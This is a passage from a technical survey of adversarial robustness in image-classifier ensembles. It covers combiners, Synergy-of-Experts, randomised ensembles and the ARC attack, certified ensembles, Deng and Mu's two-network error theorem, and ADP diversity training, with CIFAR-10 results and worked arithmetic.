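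### Average and maximum under AutoAttack

Deng and Mu tested their eight-member ensembles with both combiners. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, maximum | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 39.20 | 35.15 | 17.27 | 12.09 |
| CLDL | 37.04 | 15.30 | 15.52 | 4.51 |
| GAL | 36.76 | 9.26 | 18.01 | 10.36 |
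| ADP | 35.53 | 27.72 | 17.37 | 10.03 |
| SoE | 32.68 | 18.37 | 15.90 | 8.62 |
| TRS | 9.10 | 7.66 | 6.32 | 4.34 |

Averaging is better in every row. The combiner makes little difference to accuracy on unaltered images. CLDL, which rewards members for differing in both predictions and gradients, correctly classifies 84.15% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images with averaging and 83.69% with the maximum.

Deng and Mu suggest that a prediction pooled from several well-trained members is statistically more stable. The arithmetic above gives a more specific reason. If the ensemble averages its members' scores, an attacker has to shift the combined scores of all eight. If it takes the maximum score for each class, the attacker needs only one member to score one wrong class higher than any member scores the true class. With eight members and nine wrong classes, there are 72 ways to do this.

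If this explanation is right, the gap should be small when no member has weaknesses that the others lack. DVERGE trains each member to withstand the other members' weaknesses, and it loses 4 points on CIFAR-10. GAL, which mainly pushes the members' gradients apart, loses 27.5 points. TRS also loses little, but its score was already low.

The maximum combiner also makes PGD less reliable as a test. CLDL's robust accuracy falls from 45.32% under PGD to 37.04% under AutoAttack with averaging, but from 39.34% to 15.30% with the maximum. The likely cause is the loss PGD uses. If it is the negative logarithm of the combined true-class score, its gradient passes only through the member most confident in the true class, so PGD gets no gradient for raising a weak member's wrong-class score. AutoAttack includes a loss based on differences between class scores, which does provide that gradient.

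### Synergy-of-Experts

In *Synergy-of-Experts* (SoE), Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let one member answer alone. They argue that voting wastes the capacity of small networks, because more than half of them must learn to handle the same hard input. A system that could always pick a correct member when there was one would need only one. For three independent members that each fail 30% of the time, this would cut the failure rate from 21.6% under voting to 2.7%. Such an ideal selector can never do worse than the vote, because a correct majority always includes a correct member.

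The ideal selector needs to know the label, so SoE uses an approximation of that selector. Each member outputs the usual class probabilities and has an extra linear output, called the evaluator. The evaluator produces a single number that estimates the probability the member gives to the true class. For each input, SoE uses the prediction of the member with the highest estimate.

This differs from trusting the member with the highest stated confidence. In the three-member example, perfect evaluators would output 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, and SoE would ignore the third member. But estimating the true-class score can be as hard as classifying the image. If a member gives "dog" 0.95 in a problem with two classes, dog and cat, and its evaluator correctly outputs 0.05, the two scores together show that the image is a cat. An attacker can also target the evaluator.

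Training has two phases. The first attacks the members separately:

1. Run PGD against each of the $M$ members, which gives $M$ altered versions of every training image.
2. Give each version to all the members, and train each evaluator to match the probability that its member actually assigns to the true class.
3. Update the members mainly through whichever one already has the lowest loss on that version.

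Step 3 uses a smooth approximation to the minimum of the members' losses $\ell_j$:

$$\hat\ell = -\sigma \ln \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-\ell_j/\sigma}$$

The approximation is never above the true minimum and at most $\sigma\ln M$ below it. Its gradient gives member $j$ a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_j/\sigma}$. For two members with losses of 0.5 and 1.5 and $\sigma = 1$, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A strict minimum would train only the member that already had the lowest loss, so one member could end up learning everything.

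The first phase can miss perturbations that fool every member but aren't the worst for any single one. The second phase runs PGD against the whole system. At every step, the attack targets whichever member the evaluators select for the current image, so the target can change as the image changes. All the members and evaluators then train on the resulting images, with the same smooth minimum.

Cui and colleagues tested SoE on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using fifty-step PGD with five random starts. At a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, SoE had a robust accuracy of 47.8%, compared with 41.1% for DVERGE and 40.8% for ADP. Its clean accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 85.4% for ADP. Cui and colleagues also designed attacks that targeted the predictions and evaluators together, which lowered SoE's robust accuracy to 45.6%. At a budget of 0.06, those attacks lowered it to 22.1%, below ADP's 23.4% under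 ordinary PGD. SoE had almost no advantage against transferred attacks. At 0.03, it resisted all three variants of an attack on 78.8% of images, compared with 78.4% for the next best method.

SoE's weaker AutoAttack results in Deng and Mu's comparison are for the average and maximum combiners, so they are evidence about the members SoE trains, not about selection by evaluator.

### Drawing one member at random

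A randomised ensemble also uses one member per query, but picks it at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker may know every member and every probability, but has to choose the perturbation before the member is picked.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, used game theory to argue for randomisation. In their zero-sum game, the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to move the inputs, incurring a small penalty for each input moved or for how far it is moved. They proved that the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises. The best attack moves only inputs near the decision boundary, and the defender's best response is to relabel the regions where they land. A different attack is then best.

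They also proved that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better in this game. The defender finds the best attack on the classifier, builds a second classifier that is the best response to that attack, and picks between the two at random with suitable probabilities. In their illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Adversarial training prevents five of them but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. A fifty-fifty mixture leaves two of the original attacks fully effective, halves the success of the other six, and adds three new ones that work half the time, so an average of 6.5 attacks succeed.

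Pinot and colleagues turned the proof into a method called boosted adversarial training (BAT). They trained one network adversarially and a second on adversarial examples made against the first. The mixture uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second otherwise. On CIFAR-10, it was 55% accurate under PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Later, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) allowed the attacker to randomise too. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), the defender randomises over groups of members and over the rule that combines them.

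BAT's apparent gain came from a weak attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that PGD adapted to a randomised ensemble follows a weighted mean of the members' gradients. For linear members, this amounts to attacking a classifier that isn't in the ensemble. Suppose two equally likely linear members have perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, each has a margin of 0.8, and the attacker can move the input a distance of up to 1. Attacking either member directly fools it, so the ensemble errs half the time. Moving in the mean direction lowers both margins by only 0.71 and fools neither. An evaluation using PGD would therefore count the input as fully robust, although the ensemble's expected accuracy on it under the better attack is 50%.

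Their alternative, ARC, goes through the members one by one, starting with the most probable. For each member, it estimates the direction to the nearest decision boundary, adds just enough of that direction to the current perturbation to cross the boundary, and rescales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For two-class linear members, they proved that if every member classifies the original input correctly and a successful perturbation exists, ARC finds one.

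A BAT pair of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 61.10% under adapted PGD but only 40.71% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network scored 45.66%, so adding the second member made the defence worse. The same happened with all five architectures and four datasets tested.

The accuracy of an ensemble of three DVERGE members fell from 43.36% to 14.88% under ARC. Each member resisted about 87% of the examples made for the others but none of those made for itself. If those rates hold at 8/255, attacking one member alone would leave an expected accuracy of about 58%. ARC lowered accuracy much further by finding perturbations that worked on several members at once.

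Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, then worked out when randomising helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be two members' failure rates under attack, and let $q$ be the share of images on which an attacker can fool either member but not both with the same perturbation. Drawing at random beats the better member if and only if

$$q > |\eta_1-\eta_2|$$

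In that case, it is best to draw each member half the time, and the failure rate is $\frac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-q)$. BAT's second member has almost no robustness, and the two members' failure rates are 54% and 100%. Mixing them would beat using the first member alone only if $q$ exceeded 46% of all images, or about 84% of those on which the first member can fail. This is unlikely when attacks transfer.

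They also proved that a randomised ensemble is never less robust than its worst member, a guarantee that averaging lacks. Suppose two members can each be fooled on 30% of images, with no overlap, and are very confident when wrong. Averaging their outputs then fails on 60% of images, because the fooled member's confident error outweighs the other's correct prediction. Choosing one of the two at random, with equal probability, fails on 30% of images on average.

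BARRE, the training method that follows from these results, trains the first member adversarially and starts each new member as a copy of the previous one. It then trains the new member on attacks against the whole mixture, including that member, which keeps it from becoming too weak. During training, BARRE also recalculates the probability of drawing each member. Under ARC, five ResNet-20 members reached 47.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.99% for one network. Five members trained adversarially from different random starts reached 45.77%, so most of the gain didn't depend on BARRE.

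The main attraction of running one randomly chosen member is that it takes less computation. With four ResNet-18 members, BARRE reached 52.13% robust accuracy at 1.1 billion operations per image. MRBoost, a method for ordinary ensembles that run every member, reached 52.15% at 4.4 billion. Both store all four networks. However, BARRE's accuracy is an average over the random choice of member, and an attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new choice each time. If a perturbation fools one of five equally likely members, it succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

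### Efficient Ensemble Defense

*Two is Better than One* (Jung and Song, 2025) presents Efficient Ensemble Defense (EED), which reduces both storage and computation. EED makes all its members by pruning one adversarially trained network (deleting weights that seem unimportant). Four ways of scoring importance, each applied to three overlapping subsets of the training data, give twelve members. When pruning removes 95% of the weights from each member, four members together have a fifth as many weights as the original network.

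EED searches the 4,083 possible teams of two or more members for a small one whose members rarely fail together. It scores a team by $1 - p_{two}/p_{one}$, where $p_{one}$ is the probability that a randomly chosen member fails under attack and $p_{two}$ is the probability that two randomly chosen members both fail. If these are 40% and 10%, the score is 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.7. EED then trains the chosen team jointly.

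At inference, EED runs the members one at a time and keeps a running average of their predictions. After each member, it decides whether to stop based on the average's confidence and how much the last member changed the average. Easy images therefore need fewer members. An attacker could exploit this rule by making the first few members agree on a wrong class, so that the process stops before a more robust member runs.

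On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, EED had a robust accuracy of 48.13% under AutoAttack with 2.2 million parameters, about the same as the unpruned network's 48.02% with 11.2 million. The best of the other pruning methods reached 45.36%. EED ran 1.86 times as fast as the unpruned network, and 1.80 times as fast with early stopping turned off. Early stopping helped more when EED kept half the weights and could use a larger team, raising the speed-up from 1.27 to 1.64 times and robust accuracy from 50.76% to 52.35%.

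### CEAR and certified ensembles

All the robust accuracies so far depend on which attack was used. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the prediction. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) applies certification to ensembles of five networks. Each network learns from a teacher's softened probabilities on images with added random noise, and the noise level and amount of softening vary between networks.

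CEAR has two aggregation rules. The geometric median is the probability vector $q$ with the smallest total distance to the members' vectors $p_i$:

$$\hat q(x) = \arg\min_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{M}\|q-p_i(x)\|_2$$

In the three-member example, it matches the output of the two members that agree, so it gives the true class 0.6 and ignores the outlier. However, when Sadig and colleagues discuss the computation required, they describe this rule as averaging log-probabilities. That is a geometric mean, which would choose the wrong class in this example.

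The other rule is a weighted average, in which each member's weight is proportional to its certified accuracy on separate validation images. To correct the result in the example, the third member's weight would have to fall from 33% to below 18%, so its certified accuracy would have to be less than 44% of the others'. The weights are the same for every input, so they offer little protection against a member that is good overall but weak on a particular image.

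The certificate comes from randomised smoothing. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs the ensemble on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent class. From these samples it calculates a lower confidence limit $P_A$ on the probability of that class. If $P_A$ is above one half, the prediction can't change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(P_A)$$

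where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $P_A = 0.9$, the radius is 0.64. If $P_A$ is one half or less, the system abstains.

The guarantee covers the smoothed prediction, not a single run of the ensemble, and it holds only at the chosen confidence level because $P_A$ is estimated by sampling. It means that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The proof is the same as for a single network, as *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also found for averaged ensembles. An ensemble gets a larger radius only if its predictions vary less under noise.

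On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.25$, the geometric median, with the same noise level for every member, certified 51% of images as correct and stable at a radius of 0.5, compared with 46% for SWEEN, an earlier weighted ensemble, and 37% for one smoothed network. At $\sigma = 1$ and a radius of 1, the weighted average did best with 20%, compared with 16% for SWEEN and 11% for the single network. CEAR took about five times as long as the single network.

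Sadig and colleagues also ran three of AutoAttack's four attacks on one member at a time, with a pixel budget of 0.03. The attacks succeeded against the weighted ensemble 46% of the time, compared with 96.56% for the single network. That comparison favours the ensemble, because the attacks targeted the single network directly but had to transfer from one ensemble member to the others.

The certified radii are small compared with the changes allowed in the usual tests. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by the usual limit of 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so a certificate would need at least that radius to cover every allowed change. At a radius of 1.75, CEAR's best certified accuracy was 10%.

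## When two imperfect classifiers beat one: an error theorem

Most error theory for ensembles compares an ensemble with the average of its own members. Deng and Mu's Theorem 4.1 instead compares a two-network ensemble with a single network, and it covers only pairs of examples that lie close together but belong to different classes. On such pairs, the ensemble makes fewer errors on average than the single network, whether it combines its members by averaging or by taking the maximum. One of the theorem's assumptions also motivates Deng and Mu's training method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT).

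### Smooth networks and ambiguous pairs

Adversarial training tends to flatten a network's loss surface, so the network's outputs change more slowly as the input changes. This protects against small perturbations but makes it harder to separate two nearby examples with different labels. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measured difficulty by gradient norms and found some evidence that, compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raises the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones.

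The theorem covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron feeds all the neurons of the next layer. Its first assumption limits the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the loss gradient changes between an input and a perturbed copy:

$$\frac{\|\nabla \ell(x+\delta)-\nabla \ell(x)\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2} \le \tilde\lambda$$

A further assumption keeps the logits' response to the input within limits, so that it is neither too strong nor too weak. A constant $B$ sets the lower limit. From these assumptions, Deng and Mu derive a limit on how much the score of any class $c$ can differ between two inputs:

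$$|h_c(x)-h_c(x')| \le \kappa\,\|x-x'\|_2, \qquad \kappa = B\sqrt{C(\tilde\lambda^2-\xi)}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes. The derivation works because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of the logits' gradients, with weights that depend on the class probabilities. So if the probabilities changed sharply over a short distance, the loss gradient usually would too. The exceptions are when the logits barely depend on the input, which $B$ rules out, and when their gradients change in a way that cancels the effect, which the constant $\xi$ accounts for. Since $\xi$ can be negative, low curvature doesn't guarantee a small $\kappa$.

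An ambiguous pair is two examples $(x_i,y_i)$ and $(x_j,y_j)$ with different labels and

$$\|x_i-x_j\|_2 \le \frac{1}{J\kappa}$$

where $J$ is an adjustable number greater than 2. The score of any class therefore differs by at most $1/J$ between the two examples.

### Acceptable classifiers

The theorem also requires the networks to be acceptable classifiers, which means that they don't fail too badly on ambiguous pairs. There are two conditions:

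- With a probability $p$ of at least 42.5%, the network classifies $x_i$ correctly with a score of at least $0.5+1/J$, and its score for the same class on $x_j$, where that class is wrong, is at most $0.5+1/J$.
- Every class other than the true class and the predicted class $\hat y$ has a score of at most $(1-h_{\hat y})/(C-1)$.

An acceptable network can't classify both examples in a pair correctly. With $J = 8$, a correct prediction on $x_i$ needs a score of at least 0.625 for $y_i$. Smoothness then keeps the score for $y_i$ on $x_j$ at 0.5 or more, so the network gives $x_j$ the wrong label. The same argument applies with $x_i$ and $x_j$ swapped.

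The proof requires the score of every correct prediction to exceed 0.5 by a margin, because smoothness alone wouldn't force this error. Without the margin, a smooth network could give $y_i$ a score of 0.55 on $x_i$ and 0.45 on $x_j$, and with two classes it would classify both correctly.

### The cases

For a single network there are three possibilities. It gets only $x_i$ right, only $x_j$ right, or neither, and its error rate on the pair is 1/2, 1/2 or 1. Deng and Mu give the last case a probability of $(1-p)^2$ and divide the rest equally, so each of the other two has probability $p-p^2/2$. The expected error rate, or risk, is

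$$r_1 = \left(p-\tfrac12p^2\right) + (1-p)^2 = 1-p+\tfrac12p^2$$

For two networks there are five cases:

| First member is right on | Second member is right on | Ensemble's error rate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_i$ | $x_i$ | 1/2 | $(p-p^2/2)^2$ |
| $x_j$ | $x_j$ | 1/2 | $(p-p^2/2)^2$ |
| $x_i$ | $x_j$ | 0 | $(p-p^2/2)^2$ |
| $x_j$ | $x_i$ | 0 | $(p-p^2/2)^2$ |
| Any other combination | | at most 1 | $1-4(p-p^2/2)^2$ |

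The ensemble's advantage comes from the two cases in which the members are right on different examples. *Supplementary Material for Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) illustrates this with two classes and two one-dimensional inputs, 0.3 and 0.7. One network gives the true class 0.90 on the first input and 0.36 on the second, and the other gives it 0.37 and 0.89, so each gets one input wrong. Their averages for the true class are 0.635 and 0.625, so the ensemble gets both right. The maximum combiner also gets both right, because each network is more confident in its correct answer than the other is in its error.

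With more than two classes, averaging also needs the second condition. Suppose the first member gives the true class 0.65 and the rival class 0.35, while the second gives the true class 0.05 and the rival 0.60. The average then favours the rival by 0.475 to 0.35. The second condition rules this out, but it is unrealistic. When a network is right, the condition requires that none of the $C-1$ wrong classes score above the average score of those classes, so they must all have exactly equal scores. The argument for the maximum combiner doesn't need this condition.

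Multiplying each error rate by its probability and adding gives the bound on the ensemble's risk:

$$r_2 \le \left(p-\tfrac12p^2\right)^2 + 1-4\left(p-\tfrac12p^2\right)^2 = 1-3p^2+3p^3-\tfrac34p^4$$

This bound is below $r_1$ when $p$ exceeds about 42.5%.

### A simpler form

Deng and Mu describe $p$ as the probability of classifying an example correctly, but in their own case analysis that probability is $p-p^2/2$. The figure of $(1-p)^2$ for two errors would be right if the network's results on the two examples were independent, whereas the smoothness argument makes two correct answers impossible. Writing $q=p-p^2/2$ for the actual chance of getting a given example right simplifies both formulas:

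$$r_1 = 1-q, \qquad r_2 \le 1-3q^2$$

This rewriting follows from Deng and Mu's formulas by algebra, although they don't use it. The bound guarantees an advantage for the ensemble when $3q^2>q$, or $q>1/3$. That corresponds to $p>0.423$, which Deng and Mu round up to 42.5%. Since a network never gets both examples right, $q$ can't exceed one half.

| $q$ | Risk of one network | Bound for two networks |
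|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The bound is conservative because it counts every case in the last row of the earlier table as a complete failure. If the ensemble were right whenever either member was, its risk would be $(1-q)^2$, or 0.36 at $q=0.4$. So the theorem's lack of a guarantee below one third doesn't show that the ensemble is worse there.

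### Independence

The proof multiplies the two members' probabilities, which assumes that their successes are independent. If $s$ is the probability that the members are right on different examples and $t$ is the probability that they are right on the same one, the bound is $1-s-t/2$. With independent members and $q=0.4$, both $s$ and $t$ are 0.32, and the bound is 0.52. If the members are instead right on different examples 16% of the time and on the same example 48% of the time, neither is less accurate, but the bound rises to 0.60, the risk of a single network, and no longer guarantees an improvement. Hsu and colleagues allow for correlated failures in the second of their voting theorems, but Deng and Mu's theorem has no such version.

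The proof also treats the two examples as equally difficult. Suppose instead that every network is right on $x_i$ 80% of the time and never on $x_j$. The average chance of success is still 0.4, but the bound rises to 0.68, even if the members are independent. Such shared differences in difficulty may be common in practice. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) found that separately trained networks with the same architecture learn examples in a similar order on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several other datasets. In related evidence from language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

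Smoothness may make members less independent, so a theorem that assumes both smoothness and independence may be assuming two things that work against each other. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) limited how sharply each layer of a ResNet-18 could respond to its input. Each network became more robust, but adversarial examples transferred between the networks more often. Against attacks built on separately trained networks, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.2% for one smooth network, 26.4% for an ensemble of three and 27.5% for an ensemble of nine. When training also pushed the members' layers to respond to different directions in the input, robust accuracy was 32.2% with three members and 45.1% with nine.

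### Close pairs without an attacker

The theorem bounds the error on pairs of examples in the dataset. The proof does not cover the worst perturbation of an input or an attacker who searches for one that fools both members. The argument uses adversarial training only as the reason to expect low curvature.

Other theories do include perturbations. Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, derive exact conditions for an ensemble of robust classifiers to be more robust than any of its members, and conditions for it to be less robust. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* proves that diverse gradients and large confidence margins are necessary and sufficient for certified robustness in ensembles. It also finds that the certified robustness of standard ensembles is only marginally better than that of a single model.

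It's also unclear how many ambiguous pairs exist in ordinary image datasets. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one of another class. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the closest pair differed by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, while attacks are usually allowed to change each value by at most 0.031. They proved that a classifier can be smooth and still correct under every perturbation up to half the separation between the classes. Robustness to the usual attacks therefore doesn't require errors on these images. They blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods.

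This doesn't show that CIFAR-10 has no ambiguous pairs, because Deng and Mu's definition uses Euclidean distance and depends on the network's $\kappa$. They recorded a curvature of about 0.06 in networks trained with ADP, but the distance limit also depends on $B$ and $\xi$. Their definition requires adjusting $J$ until at least one pair qualifies. But $J$ must stay above 2, so the two examples can be at most $1/(2\kappa)$ apart, and there may be no pairs that close.

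Some other examples are hard because the image looks ambiguous or the label is wrong. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) ranked the images in CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, by their difficulty under PGD, and most of the hardest were of these two kinds. A second network that agrees with a wrong label is no improvement.

Deng and Mu acknowledge that the theorem covers only two MLPs, and they hope to extend it to larger ensembles, other architectures and other combiners. Their experiments use ensembles of eight ResNet-20 members, to which the theorem doesn't directly apply. They also want to test iGAT on larger datasets such as ImageNet and to study geometric properties other than curvature.

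### Testing the assumptions

Deng and Mu checked parts of the acceptability assumption on CIFAR-10 images that they had altered with PGD attacks on the whole ensemble. The checks are indirect because these images, though hard, aren't ambiguous pairs. The table's first and last columns are their measurements. The middle column is the share of predictions that were correct multiplied by the share of those correct predictions with a score of at least 0.5, which they report only for the iGAT versions.

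| Training method | Members' predictions that are correct | Correct with a score of at least 0.5 | Errors that meet the second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 41.92% | – | 68.74% |
| ADP with iGAT | 45.98% | 26.0% | 73.12% |
| DVERGE | 46.25% | – | 78.99% |
| DVERGE with iGAT | 47.82% | 38.2% | 80.19% |
| CLDL | 50.37% | – | 78.39% |
| CLDL with iGAT | 51.02% | 25.8% | 80.87% |

The first column measures the share of correct answers, which corresponds to $q$, and all six figures are well above one third. Deng and Mu treat it as an estimate of $p$, which would put ADP just below the threshold for $p$. The middle column is less favourable, because the theorem counts only correct predictions with scores of at least $0.5+1/J$. Two of the three iGAT ensembles fall below one third even at a cut-off of 0.5. With $J=10$, the cut-off is 0.6 and DVERGE with iGAT also falls below one third, at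 31.9%. A larger $J$ lowers the cut-off but requires the pairs to be closer together.

The last column tests the second condition on wrong predictions, where it requires the true class to score at least $(1-h_{\hat y})/(C-1)$. Between a fifth and a third of errors fail this test. For correct predictions, which the column doesn't cover, the condition requires equal scores on all the wrong classes.

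Deng and Mu also compared an ensemble with a single network. An ADP ensemble trained with iGAT reached 46.25% accuracy under PGD and 84.95% on clean images. One adversarially trained ResNet-18, which took up almost five times as much storage, reached 38.33% and 81.23%. This supports the claim that several small networks can beat a larger one, but it is weak evidence for the theorem's explanation because the ensemble also had a diversity penalty and iGAT's additional training, while the single network had only standard adversarial training.

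### Why weak members matter

The same case analysis shows why a designer might concentrate on the weak member. If the two members have different chances of success, $q_0$ and $q_1$, the bound becomes $1-3q_0q_1$. This guarantees that the ensemble beats the first member only if $q_1$ is above one third, however good the first member is. For example, with $q_0=0.45$ and $q_1=0.30$, the bound is 0.595, worse than the first member's own risk of 0.55. Raising $q_1$ to 0.40 lowers the bound to 0.46. Raising $q_0$ to its maximum of 0.50 instead lowers the bound only to 0.55, which is still worse than the first member's new risk of 0.50.

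Each member must be accurate and must also avoid being too confident when it is wrong. When the members are right on different examples, the ensemble succeeds only because each error has a lower score than the other member's correct answer. Deng and Mu therefore penalize the highest wrong-class score among the members. Correct answers also need high scores, so iGAT's allocation rule sends each hard example mostly to members that already do relatively well on it.

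The theorem doesn't prove that either measure works, and the allocation rule may break the theorem's independence assumption by encouraging members to specialise. Specialisation could still help. Suppose one member is right only on $x_i$ and the other only on $x_j$, each 80% of the time and independently. The average chance of success is still 0.4, but the bound falls from 0.52 to 0.36.

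## Making members disagree about the wrong classes

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training rewards ensemble members for putting their wrong-class scores on different classes while all of them still favour the true class. If each member's most likely mistake is a different class, a perturbation that misleads them all may still leave the true class with the highest average score. Pang and colleagues introduced ADP in 2019, and AdvEOAP applied the idea to attacked images in 2025.

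### Why ADP leaves the true class out

Earlier research on ensembles mostly defined diversity as members making errors on different inputs. This suits weak classifiers, which make many errors anyway. Deep networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, so a penalty can make their training errors more diverse only by causing some members to misclassify images they would have classified correctly. Pang and colleagues expected the lost accuracy to outweigh the benefit.

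Later experiments on ordinary accuracy support them. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, found that negative correlation, an established penalty on shared errors, made training unstable unless its weight was 0.00001 or below. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four penalties that push the members' whole predictions apart, including the true-class score. The penalties improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones. Large networks classify most images confidently and correctly, and members can differ on such an image only if at least one becomes less sure of the right answer. ResNet-20 is closer in size to the small networks in that study.

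Pang and colleagues also considered the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. They proved that subtracting it from the cross-entropy loss, with weight $\lambda$, leaves no minimum at which all the scores lie strictly between 0 and 1. At such a minimum, each of the $N$ members would have to satisfy

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\log\frac{h_y\,(1-h^i_y)}{h^i_y\,(1-h_y)} = \frac{1}{h^i_y}$$

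where $h^i_y$ is member $i$'s score for the true class and $h_y$ is the average. The right-hand side is always positive. For the member with the highest true-class score, the logarithm is zero or negative, so the equation can't hold for every member. The divergence can also override the cross-entropy, so that a wrong prediction gets a low total loss.

### The determinant

ADP therefore measures diversity only among the wrong classes. For a given image, take each member's scores, delete the one for the true class, and rescale the remaining $C-1$ scores into a vector of length 1. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $U$, the ensemble diversity is

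$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(U^\top U)$$

Each entry of $U^\top U$ is the cosine of the angle between two members' vectors. For two members whose vectors are at an angle $\theta$, the determinant is $1-\cos^2\theta$, or $\sin^2\theta$. With more members, it is the squared volume of the slanted box that has the vectors as its edges. The volume is 1 if all the vectors are perpendicular and 0 if the box is flat, as happens when two members divide their wrong-class scores in the same proportions.

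Suppose there are four classes and three members, and every member gives the true class 0.7:

| How each member places the other 0.3 | Diversity | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All on one wrong class, different for each member | 1 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| 0.2 on its own wrong class, 0.05 on each of the others | 0.5 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| 0.1 on every wrong class | 0 | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
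| All on the same wrong class | 0 | (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) |

The first three ensembles make the same prediction on the unaltered image, but they can behave differently under attack. Suppose a perturbation moves 0.4 of each member's score from the true class to the wrong class that the member already prefers. In the first row, every member then gives the true class 0.3 and a wrong class 0.7, so all three are wrong, but their average of (0.3, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23) is still right. In the last row, the average is (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0), which is wrong. The benefit depends on averaging, since the maximum combiner would be wrong in both cases.

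The attacker can also look for a perturbation that moves all three members towards the same wrong class. ADP does little to stop this directly, because its penalty covers only the scores on training images, not how the scores change around those images. ADP may hinder PGD on the cross-entropy loss, because the gradient weights each wrong class by its current score and so pushes each member towards the wrong class it already scores highest. An attack aimed at a single wrong class avoids this problem.

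Full orthogonality also limits the size of the ensemble. Scores can't be negative, so two members' vectors are perpendicular only if no wrong class gets a positive score from both. Each member must then give a positive score to at least one wrong class that every other member scores at zero, so there can't be more members than wrong classes. The limit is three members for four classes and nine for CIFAR-10. Above the limit, the determinant is always zero and its logarithm, which ADP uses in training, is minus infinity. Mehrtens and colleagues replaced the determinant with an average distance between pairs of members, which let them train 11 members on CIFAR-10.

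### The entropy term

The full ADP loss for one image is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log h^i_y(x) \;-\; \alpha\,H\big(h(x)\big) \;-\; \beta\,\log \mathrm{ED}$$

where $h(x)$ is the average prediction and $H(h) = -\sum_c h_c\log h_c$ is its Shannon entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. In the table above, it is 0.94 for the first three rows and 0.61 for the last. The entropy term can't tell the first three ensembles apart, but the determinant can.

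However, the determinant helps only when combined with the entropy term. Pang and colleagues proved that if $\alpha=0$, the best solution for every member is to give the true class a score of 1, whatever the value of $\beta$, just as it is without any penalty. This is because the determinant depends only on how a member divides its wrong-class scores, not on how large they are. A member that gives the true class 0.999 and its own wrong class 0.001 contributes as much diversity as one that gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The cross-entropy can therefore shrink the wrong-class scores towards zero without reducing diversity.

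The entropy term keeps those scores from vanishing. If $\alpha>0$ and $\beta=0$, every member gives the true class the same score $p$, and the average prediction is equal for all the wrong classes. The loss then depends only on $p$, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac1p = \frac{\alpha}{N}\log\frac{p\,(C-1)}{1-p}$$

With three members and four classes, $p=0.7$ corresponds to $\alpha\approx2.2$. Pang and colleagues used $\alpha=2$ with three members on CIFAR-10, which makes $p$ about 0.59.

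Label smoothing has a similar effect. It replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number and divides the rest equally among the other classes. But label smoothing fixes each member's wrong-class scores, while the entropy term fixes only the average across members. The members can therefore still divide the wrong classes among themselves, which the determinant rewards. If $N$ divides $C-1$, both terms can reach their best values at once. Each member then gives $N(1-p)/(C-1)$ to each class in its own group of $(C-1)/N$ wrong classes and zero to the other wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, three members would take three wrong classes each, at about 0.14 per class.

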